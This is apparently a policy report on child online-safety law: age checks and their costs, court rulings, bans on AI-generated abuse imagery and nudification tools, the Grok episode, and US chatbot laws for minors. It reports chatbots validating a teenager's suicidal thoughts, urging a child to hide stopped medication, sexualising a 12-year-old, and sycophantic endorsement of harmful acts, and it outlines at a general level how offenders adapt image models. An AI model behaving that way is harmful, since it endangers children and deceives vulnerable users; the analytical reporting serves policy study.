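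Ofcom found that the direct costs of age checks already in use were "not prohibitively high" and matched its earlier estimates. Its sample was 32 pornography, dating and social media services (Miah and Littlewood 2026, *Online Safety*). A service that closed or blocked British visitors because it could not afford the checks is unlikely to be in that sample. For pornography sites, lost visitors may cost more than the checks. The Independent reported that Pornhub lost 31 percent of its British visitors between July and August 2025, and xHamster lost 28 percent.

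In a Texas case about pornography sites, the trial judge cited a cost of at least $40,000 for 100,000 age checks, or 40 cents each. At that price, checking the five million adults in the example above would cost $2 million. This is a small sum for a social media company, but a lot for a free website that earns a fraction of a cent from each visit.

Age checks also put users at risk, because the identity documents they submit become a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a customer-support contractor. Discord had used the images to review appeals about age, so those affected presumably included people whom an automatic check had misjudged. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checks identities for companies such as TikTok and X, had left login details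 exposed for more than a year. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

### Whether the costs favour large companies

A fixed cost is easier to bear for a company with more users. If legal advice on a risk assessment costs £5,000, a forum with 500 members pays £10 per member, and a platform with 50 million pays a hundredth of a penny. Fees charged per check don't favour large companies in this way, though large companies can negotiate discounts or build their own software.

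In December 2024 the volunteer who ran Microcosm, a British host of about 300 small forums, including a popular one for London cyclists, announced that they would close because of the Online Safety Act. The Hamster Forum also closed and directed its members to Instagram. These operators cited the work and legal risk of compliance, but the duties then approaching concerned illegal content, so their decisions are not evidence about the cost of age checks. Ofcom insisted that small, low-risk services had little to do. The operators may have had reason to doubt this, since the maximum fine of £18 million also applies to hobbyists.

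In August 2025 Bluesky, a small social network, blocked users in Mississippi because it lacked the resources to comply with a state law requiring age checks for everyone. Facebook and Instagram stayed. Research on privacy law also suggests that regulation can favor large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's general privacy regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for these suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated.

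Meta, Google and TikTok have all sued over AB 1709, and large companies would be unlikely to spend so much fighting these laws if they wanted them to burden their rivals. Regulators also concentrate on large platforms. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and California courts must consider a platform's size when setting a penalty. The rules can therefore burden small services more relative to their size while costing the largest companies far more in total. A rule against recommendations, unlike a paperwork requirement, threatens how those companies make money.

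### What age checks have changed for children

Age checks have spread quickly in Britain. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). The count does not show whether the checks protected children.

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement pornography services report*, which tracked children's online activity rather than surveying them, found that 8 percent of 8- to 14-year-olds online had visited a pornography service. One child accounted for more than half of the time spent there, so Ofcom analysed that child's data separately. VerifyMy's *Online Safety* cites the study as finding that 87 percent of the visits lasted under 30 seconds and that 4 percent of children in the study reached a site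 without checks. VerifyMy, which sells age checks, interprets the short visits as children being turned away. This is plausible, though some children may have clicked by accident or left in disgust.

Ofcom's survey figures, reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, suggest that few children evade age checks. Only 5 percent said they had bypassed one, although 16 percent thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a virtual private network (VPN) in the previous six months. A VPN can make a British visitor appear to be in another country, but children also use VPNs for other reasons. Ofcom estimated that daily VPN use across all ages rose from about 650,000 people before the July 2025 deadline to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November.

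An American study by David Lang and colleagues found more displacement. It compared Google searches in states that required age checks on pornography sites with searches in similar states that did not. Searches for Pornhub, which had blocked visitors in many of these states, fell by 51 percent. Searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent. Google's data do not show the searchers' ages, so children may have behaved differently.

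Australia has the best before-and-after data on social media. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent before the ban took effect in December 2025 to 42.1 percent three months afterwards. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, since children can watch many videos without an account or use someone else's.

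Of the children who kept accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it had estimated their age wrongly. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer used VPNs or got help from parents, perhaps because so few needed to. The early failure was thus mainly due to weak enforcement, and it does not show how well the ban would work if platforms checked everyone.

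An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents found a steeper drop in account ownership, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The age groups and dates differed slightly, but parents may also have been unaware of some accounts. Among the children eSafety followed, the share of parents unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Children also used messaging apps and online games more often. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and two-thirds of parents continued to support the law. Without a comparison group, eSafety can't attribute all these changes to the ban.

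Companies' own totals are larger but less useful, because many children had several accounts, some of them unused. Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and Meta later put its first-year total at 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

### What American courts have allowed

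In 1997 the Supreme Court objected that the Communications Decency Act's age checks would keep adults from lawful speech. In June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The outcome depended on how strictly the Court examined the law. Under "strict scrutiny", a government must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim, and most laws fail. Under "intermediate scrutiny", a law must serve an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that adults have no right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age, so the burden on them was only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan and two others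 would have applied strict scrutiny, as the Court had in earlier cases, though Kagan thought Texas might still win.

The ruling does not settle whether a state can require proof of age to see speech that is lawful for minors, a category that includes almost everything on social media. NetChoice and its allies have brought most of the cases on that question.

| Case | Law | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
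| Moody v. NetChoice (Supreme Court, 2024) | Florida and Texas limits on content moderation | Returned to lower courts; a platform's choice of posts under its own standards is protected expression | Feeds that respond only to users' behaviour |
| NetChoice v. Bonta (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | California limits on addictive feeds for minors | Most of the law stayed in force | Age checks, because the state had not yet written the rules |
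| Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier (Eleventh Circuit, 2025) | Florida ban on some accounts under 14, with parental consent at 14 and 15 | Florida could enforce the law during the case | The final ruling on whether it is constitutional |
| NetChoice v. Yost (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Ohio parental consent for accounts under 16 | The law survived a challenge to it as a whole | Challenges to its use against particular platforms |

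According to the California committee's analysis, the last two courts used different standards. The Eleventh Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, while the Sixth applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the law. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law for the time being, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. States have won more often since Paxton than they did before it, but they don't know exactly how much regulation the courts will allow.

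### The case for regulating design

Child-safety advocates increasingly ask for rules on how a product works rather than on what people say on it. Banning autoplay, for example, does not require an official to judge any video, because autoplay keeps a child watching whatever the videos are about. The child can keep an account, friends and searches, which answers much of the Trevor Project's objection. The duty also falls on the company that built the feature, rather than on parents to supervise its use. Even Australia moved in this direction in March 2026, when its communications minister tied the definition of a restricted platform more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful features.

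Regulating addictive design also has a legal advantage. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that addictive design is not protected speech. A federal district judge accepted this argument in August 2026, in a similar case in which EPIC had submitted a brief.

Recommendations are harder to classify than autoplay, because choosing which of several thousand posts to show someone is both engineering and editing. In its complaint against AB 1709, Meta says the law would make California "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). This exaggerates, since the state would not choose any posts. But a teenager whose feed shows only accounts they already follow will see different speech from one with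 a personalised feed, and may never find an unfamiliar writer or support group.

A design duty also depends heavily on how legislators define it. The Kids Online Safety Act set a duty to design against depression and eating disorders, so a company would have to predict which posts contribute to them. AB 1709 names the features instead, so a company can comply without judging any post. That makes it the better test of whether design can be separated from content. The three companies sued in early November 2026 to stop the law before it takes effect in January.

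## Laws on AI-generated sexual images of children

Unlike a social media feed, which selects existing pictures, an AI image generator makes new ones, and some users ask it for sexual images of children. Legislatures first made sure that their bans on such images covered AI-made ones, then began regulating the software that produces them. They now use four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
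|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on images | Britain's Protection of Children Act | Anyone who might make, keep or share one | Police have to find the offender |
| Ban on tools | Britain's two offences of 2026 | People who make or supply the tool | Many tools have lawful uses too |
| Takedown duty | US Take It Down Act | Platforms | The image is already online, and some requests are false |
| Testing rules | Britain's testing defence | Ministers and the testers they authorise | A test can itself create an illegal image |

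### Bans on the images

British law already covered realistic AI-made abuse images before image generators existed. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act has covered any "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. A 2009 law added drawings and cartoons.

The US Constitution makes such a ban harder. Congress banned computer-generated child pornography in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2002. The Court had allowed bans on child pornography because making it harms a child, and it reasoned that a wholly artificial picture has no such victim. Congress then banned artificial images that are obscene, and the law still forbids altered pictures of a real, identifiable child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making abuse images with the image generator Stable Diffusion.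 The judge relied on a 1969 ruling that protects the possession of obscene material at home. Other charges remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

The 2002 reasoning fits AI images less well than it fitted the computer graphics of the time, because offenders can train a model on photographs of a particular child. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a web page linking to models that generated images of 128 named victims of abuse.

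### Bans on the tools

Offenders usually start with an ordinary image model and adapt it. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the model as it is and trains a small file of adjustments to add to it. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), this can take as few as 20 pictures of a child and 15 minutes. In Britain, it was already a crime to possess the resulting images but not the adapted models, which offenders sold for profit.

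The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including programs, files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no exemption for developers, but it would be hard to argue that a company made a general image model for this purpose. A model tuned for adult pornography that also readily produces sexual images of children is a harder case. Its supplier would have to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was made or adapted for creating abuse images. A website that hosts users' models is not liable if it did not know about such a model when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out.

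The Act also bans "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. This offence has a broader test, which is met if a reasonable person would consider that somebody made or supplied the tool for that use. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not a crime.

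The nudification offence takes its definition of an image from an older offence about pictures of adults. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) traces the nudification offence to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer. Parliament therefore passed this offence, the broader restriction on AI tools, mainly on behalf of women. It took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers had still not brought the offence on child abuse tools into force in late August.

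### Grok and the nudification rules

The nudification clause had become urgent after users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. The requests began in late December 2025, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Musk joined in by requesting a picture of himself in a bikini, then warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

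The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children, which suggests that more than 99 percent were of adults. Many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear, so the estimate is not a count of illegal images.

X first restricted the feature to paying users, and in mid-January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X. On 12 January the British government announced that creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so services would have to act to prevent it rather than wait for complaints.

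In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems whose purpose is to create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and systems put on the market without reasonable safeguards against creating such material. Companies had until 2 December to comply. The same package postponed many of the AI Act's other duties, so members who disliked the delay could cite the ban as a gain. A separate directive would make it a crime to adapt AI systems for child sexual abuse. The Parliament approved its position on the directive by 599 votes to 2 in June 2025, and in October 2026 the IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act.

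In the United States, police have arrested people for making abuse images with Grok, sometimes after reports from X. Victims have sued xAI, which has also sued a user. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI challenged the law in July 2026 as a violation of free speech. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, thinks Grok and nudification apps both deserve contempt, but he agrees with xAI that the Minnesota law is far too broad.

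### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the best-known American law on these images, began with the case of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude pictures of her from ordinary photographs and shared them on Snapchat. Some stayed online for months until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the act, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Congress passed it almost without opposition, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

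Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate image of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made, carries a maximum sentence of two years if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a minor. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. A request must identify the image, be signed and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek fines from platforms that fail to do so. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026 and has since advertised *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), an event for librarians.

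Civil-liberties groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, mostly objected to the Act's removal duty. Platforms risk a fine for keeping an image but not for deleting one, so they have an incentive to delete whatever anyone complains about. The Act sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest its removal. Copyright law has both, yet Jennifer Urban and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly a third of the automated copyright requests they examined were questionable. Critics also feared that the Act would be used for political ends. Trump had told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". EFF added that the Act does not clearly exempt encrypted messaging.

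Supporters replied that victims cannot wait for a court while pictures spread through their school, and that platforms had often ignored them. In a 2024 experiment that supports this, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, and none of the others in three weeks. A legal duty evidently changes what a platform does. But the experiment does not show that the duty had to omit an appeal, which could take place after the image is removed. The NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill on unauthorised digital likenesses, includes a procedure for contesting removals, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

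Child-safety framing mattered here because the law's hardest cases involve adults. A sexual image of a 14-year-old is illegal whether or not she agreed to it, so a platform that deletes it quickly is unlikely to suppress lawful speech. A similar image of an adult may be lawful pornography or a crime depending on consent, which moderators cannot see. The campaign relied heavily on teenagers' stories, while the objections were mostly about images of adults. Those objections persuaded only two House members.

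Britain adopted its own 48-hour rule in 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), platforms must run "proportionate systems and processes" for taking down reported images, so a platform that misses a single image has not necessarily broken the law.

### Testing a model without breaking the law

If a company tests its image model by asking for child sexual abuse material and the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. Good intentions are not a general defence, and the main US statute on possession protects only people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. To avoid this risk, a company can check whether the model can produce both adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children, and infer that it could probably combine them. This indirect test does not show whether the model's filters would stop a determined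 user.

Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, acknowledged that British companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) also warned that testers could face prosecution. The government responded with a defence for testers authorised by a minister. Under the process described in the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), Parliament must first approve detailed regulations. The minister can then authorise particular organisations, set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. Testers who break the conditions may commit a new offence punishable by a fine. The power to make these regulations took effect in June 2026, but testers have no protection under the scheme until ministers use it.

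The clause originally covered only tools for making child abuse images. In November 2025 the government extended it to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults. Child protection led to a measure that also helps adults, and researchers who want to test AI models had good reason to welcome it.

The defence permits testing but does not require it. The IWF wants the government to make companies test models before release. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) cites a poll of 2,204 British adults in which 78 percent agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms. The question was about harms in general, so the answers do not show how much mentioning children adds to support for testing.

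### LAION and the search of training data

Developers can also search a model's training data for abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory did this for LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers had used the list to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel could not lawfully view the images, so he picked out links that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, ran the images through hash matching and sent suspected cases to child-protection organisations for confirmation. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

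This is fewer than one link in a million, but it is certainly an undercount, because many links were dead and hash matching finds only listed images. Thiel cautioned that a few thousand such pictures may not have much effect on what a model can do, since it can combine what it learned from legal pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Removing abuse images from training data prevents further use of the victims' pictures, but it does not make the model safe.

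LAION withdrew the list and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version without 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. Several large AI companies had promised that April to check their training data. One company's checks later introduced a misleading statistic into the debate.

### What the American reports count

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon submitted 380,000 of them after scanning training data for known abuse images of real children. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. In July 2025, before this was known, the New York Times had reported that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet".

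The confusion arose partly because NCMEC's reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies ticked it for different things, from new AI-made images to old photographs in a dataset. Amazon had also set its matching threshold low enough to produce "a high percentage of false positives", so many of its reports probably did not concern abuse material. NCMEC complained that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

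By then the number had reached Congress. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping abuse material out of AI models cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". Amazon's reports were actually about training data, so an accurate description of them would have supported the bill better.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke down the total for 2025, more than 1.5 million reports:

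| What the report concerned | Reports, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| A link to AI that the company did not explain | 133,000 |
| Users trying to make abuse images from uploaded pictures and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that others found in training data | 12,000 |
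| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports therefore came from searches of training data, and fewer than one in 200 clearly concerned users with newly generated images. The smaller figure understates misuse, because the attempts and alterations also involve people using AI to exploit children, and some of the unexplained reports probably do too. Still, all the categories of user misuse in the table add up to about 185,000 reports, or an eighth of the headline figure.

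### What the IWF counts

The IWF's numbers are smaller and more reliable, because its analysts look at each image. They found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which the Home Office reports in its factsheet as an increase of 26,385 percent. The percentage is correct, but it is so large mainly because the starting count was only 13. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500.

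That fall did not last, as the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These totals also depend on where analysts look, because one forum can contain thousands of images. Of the 311,610 reports the IWF confirmed in 2025, only 491 contained realistic AI material, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

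AI-generated material is a small share of child sexual abuse imagery, but it can still do serious harm. The IWF classed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), hundreds of British under-18s asked a helpline in early 2026 to remove faked or altered sexual images of themselves, though some of these images may not have been made with AI.

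### The dispute over open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained model, which is a set of numbers, and run it on their own computer. A user can then switch off the filters or adapt the model, and the developer cannot see this or take the model back. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then many people had copies.

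Defenders of open models reply that restricting new models would not remove existing ones from circulation, but would burden researchers, artists and small companies with no interest in abuse. In a July 2024 report, the US Commerce Department accepted that open models were already contributing to such images, but advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict the models. The Grok case also weakens the argument that openness is the main problem, since xAI ran the service itself and could have blocked the requests from the start. However, X could restrict Grok within weeks, while nobody can restrict a model that an offender has already downloaded.

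Testing before release would help less with open models than with services like Grok. An open model may refuse every request in the laboratory and still be trained later, on 20 photographs, to depict a particular child. Developers could instead leave sexual images out of the original training data, so that later training has less to build on. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many users disliked the result and kept using version 1.5.

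Britain's offence on child abuse tools mostly avoids this dispute, because it targets the person who adapts a model. The nudification rules in Britain and the EU come closer to covering the original developer, because they depend on whether the supplier took reasonable precautions. A company that runs its own service can keep adding filters as users find ways around them. For an open-weight model, a court would mainly have to judge what the developer did before publishing it.

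## Chatbot laws for minors: what they require and what they leave out

Sexual images of children are illegal whoever asks for them, but most of what a chatbot writes to a teenager is lawful. Praise, a declaration of love or a diet tip harms only some children in some conversations, so it is hard to write a rule against it. Legislators are still trying. Since 2025, lawmakers in 49 American states have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in fields such as health care, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Two lawsuits by bereaved parents did much to prompt these bills.

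### Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She alleged that they had released a product they knew was dangerous for children, that its chatbots had drawn her son into sexual and romantic exchanges, and that nobody had raised an alarm when he wrote about killing himself.

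Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let Garcia pursue claims about the app's design. The company could have raised the free-speech defence again with more evidence, although *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the judge as having rejected it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered the defence.

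In October 2025, while fighting this and other lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month, though they could still make stories and videos with its characters. About two weeks earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a California bill because he feared it would have much the same effect. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

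Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had first used ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody ended the conversations or told his parents.

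OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it argued that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, had bypassed its safeguards and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. If he did receive that many, this also supports the parents' case for stronger laws, because it suggests that pointing a child to a helpline, the main duty in California's first chatbot law, may not be enough. The committee's July 2026 analysis still describes the Raines' claims as allegations and reports no verdict.

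After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive a notice if its system detects acute distress. Eight states also jointly sued the company in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

### Evidence of harm and benefit

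Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for company, but they don't measure the effects. According to PYMNTS, Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and that a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites figures from Minnesota's attorney general that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 percent do so daily. The estimates probably differ because the surveys distinguished companions from ordinary chatbots in different ways.

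Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in 2025 that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Of those, 93 percent said the advice was helpful, but people may find advice helpful because it agrees with them.

Lawsuits and complaints are better evidence of what chatbots have written. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a list of parents' reports. In one, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and how to hide this from their parents. Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such exchanges are, because only the companies have the full logs.

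Showing that a chatbot caused a death or an illness is harder, because teenagers may turn to chatbots when they are already unhappy. The committee's analysis cites an OpenAI estimate that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users of all ages at the time, and some of them would have had these conditions without it.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but the best-known ones tested adults. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human respondents. After a single exchange with a flattering model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or repair it, and more convinced that they were right. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people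 to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much they used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Other trials found benefits. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults by Michael Heinz and colleagues, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians helped build Therabot and supervised its conversations, so we can infer little from the result about a commercial app that earns more when people use it longer.

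This evidence supports a duty to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm much better than it supports time limits or bans on companion chatbots. Chatbots have encouraged self-harm in documented conversations, and no child benefits from that, so lawmakers do not need a controlled trial to justify the duty. A time limit or ban would also take away whatever comfort lonely teenagers get from companions, and there is little direct evidence on whether minors would be better off.

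### The laws and bills compared

California's SB 243 allows a companion chatbot to operate only if the company has a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis line, according to the text on LegiScan's *CA SB243*. This requirement protects users of any age. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom thought this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a company can make such answers rare but can hardly prove that a language model will never give them.

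SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" instead. It builds on a framework that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed as a ballot measure. Its sponsors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

New York's S 9051 passed the legislature by votes of 137 to 0 and 60 to 0, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and under its text it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

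The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill reached the Senate's calendar in May (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2026) but had not received a floor vote as of June. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April, and Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June.

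In the two tables below, a dash means that published summaries of a federal bill describe no such rule.

| Law or bill | Chatbots covered | Age checks | Bans for minors | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | None; extra duties toward known minors | Sexual images and urging sexual conduct | None, but a break reminder every three hours |
| California AB 1064 (2025, vetoed) | Companion chatbots | Method left to the company | Any companion foreseeably capable of listed harms | None |
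| California SB 1119 (2026) | Companion chatbots | Age signal from the device or other state rules, or treat everyone as a child | 14 kinds of output, including romance and excessive praise | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes this |
| New York S 9051 (2026) | Almost any conversational AI | Before any user gets a listed feature | 12 kinds of feature, including flattery and personal opinions | None |
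| GUARD Act | AI chatbots, with stricter rules for companions | Every account | AI companions; sexual content; soliciting self-harm or violence | — |
| CHATBOT Act | AI chatbots that minors use | — | — | Parents can set them |
| SAFE KIDS Act | AI chatbots that children use | — | Emotional manipulation, advertising and sexual deepfakes | — |

| Law or bill | Monitoring for self-harm | Alerts to parents | Audits | Who may sue |
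|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Crisis protocol for users of any age | None | None, but annual reports to the state | Anyone injured |
| AB 1064 | None | None | None | Attorney general; harmed children and their parents |
| SB 1119 | Crisis protocol, with extra steps for imminent threats | To a linked parent, or a direct route to a crisis line instead | By 2029, then every two years | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents, for some duties |
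| S 9051 | None, but an older law requires it | None | None | Attorney general |
| GUARD Act | — | — | — | Prosecutors, who can seek criminal penalties |
| CHATBOT Act | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Crisis protocol | Prompt notice of imminent harm | Every year, with public summaries | — |

Legal definitions of a "companion" chatbot cover far more than apps such as Character.AI. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which ChatGPT and Gemini arguably can. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is broader still. It covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, contrary to a Tech Times report that it leaves general-purpose assistants alone. Its exemptions are narrow, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out. A research or customer-service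 chatbot is exempt only if it cannot respond on any other topic.

New York's law also requires age checks of adults. Although it defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, a company may give the listed features to an adult only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a known minor. Those features include using personal matters from an earlier session, so a New Yorker who wants ChatGPT to remember last week's conversation about a divorce will have to pass some kind of age check. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would have gone further and frozen existing accounts until their owners verified their age, according to PolicySoup's *GUARD Act*.

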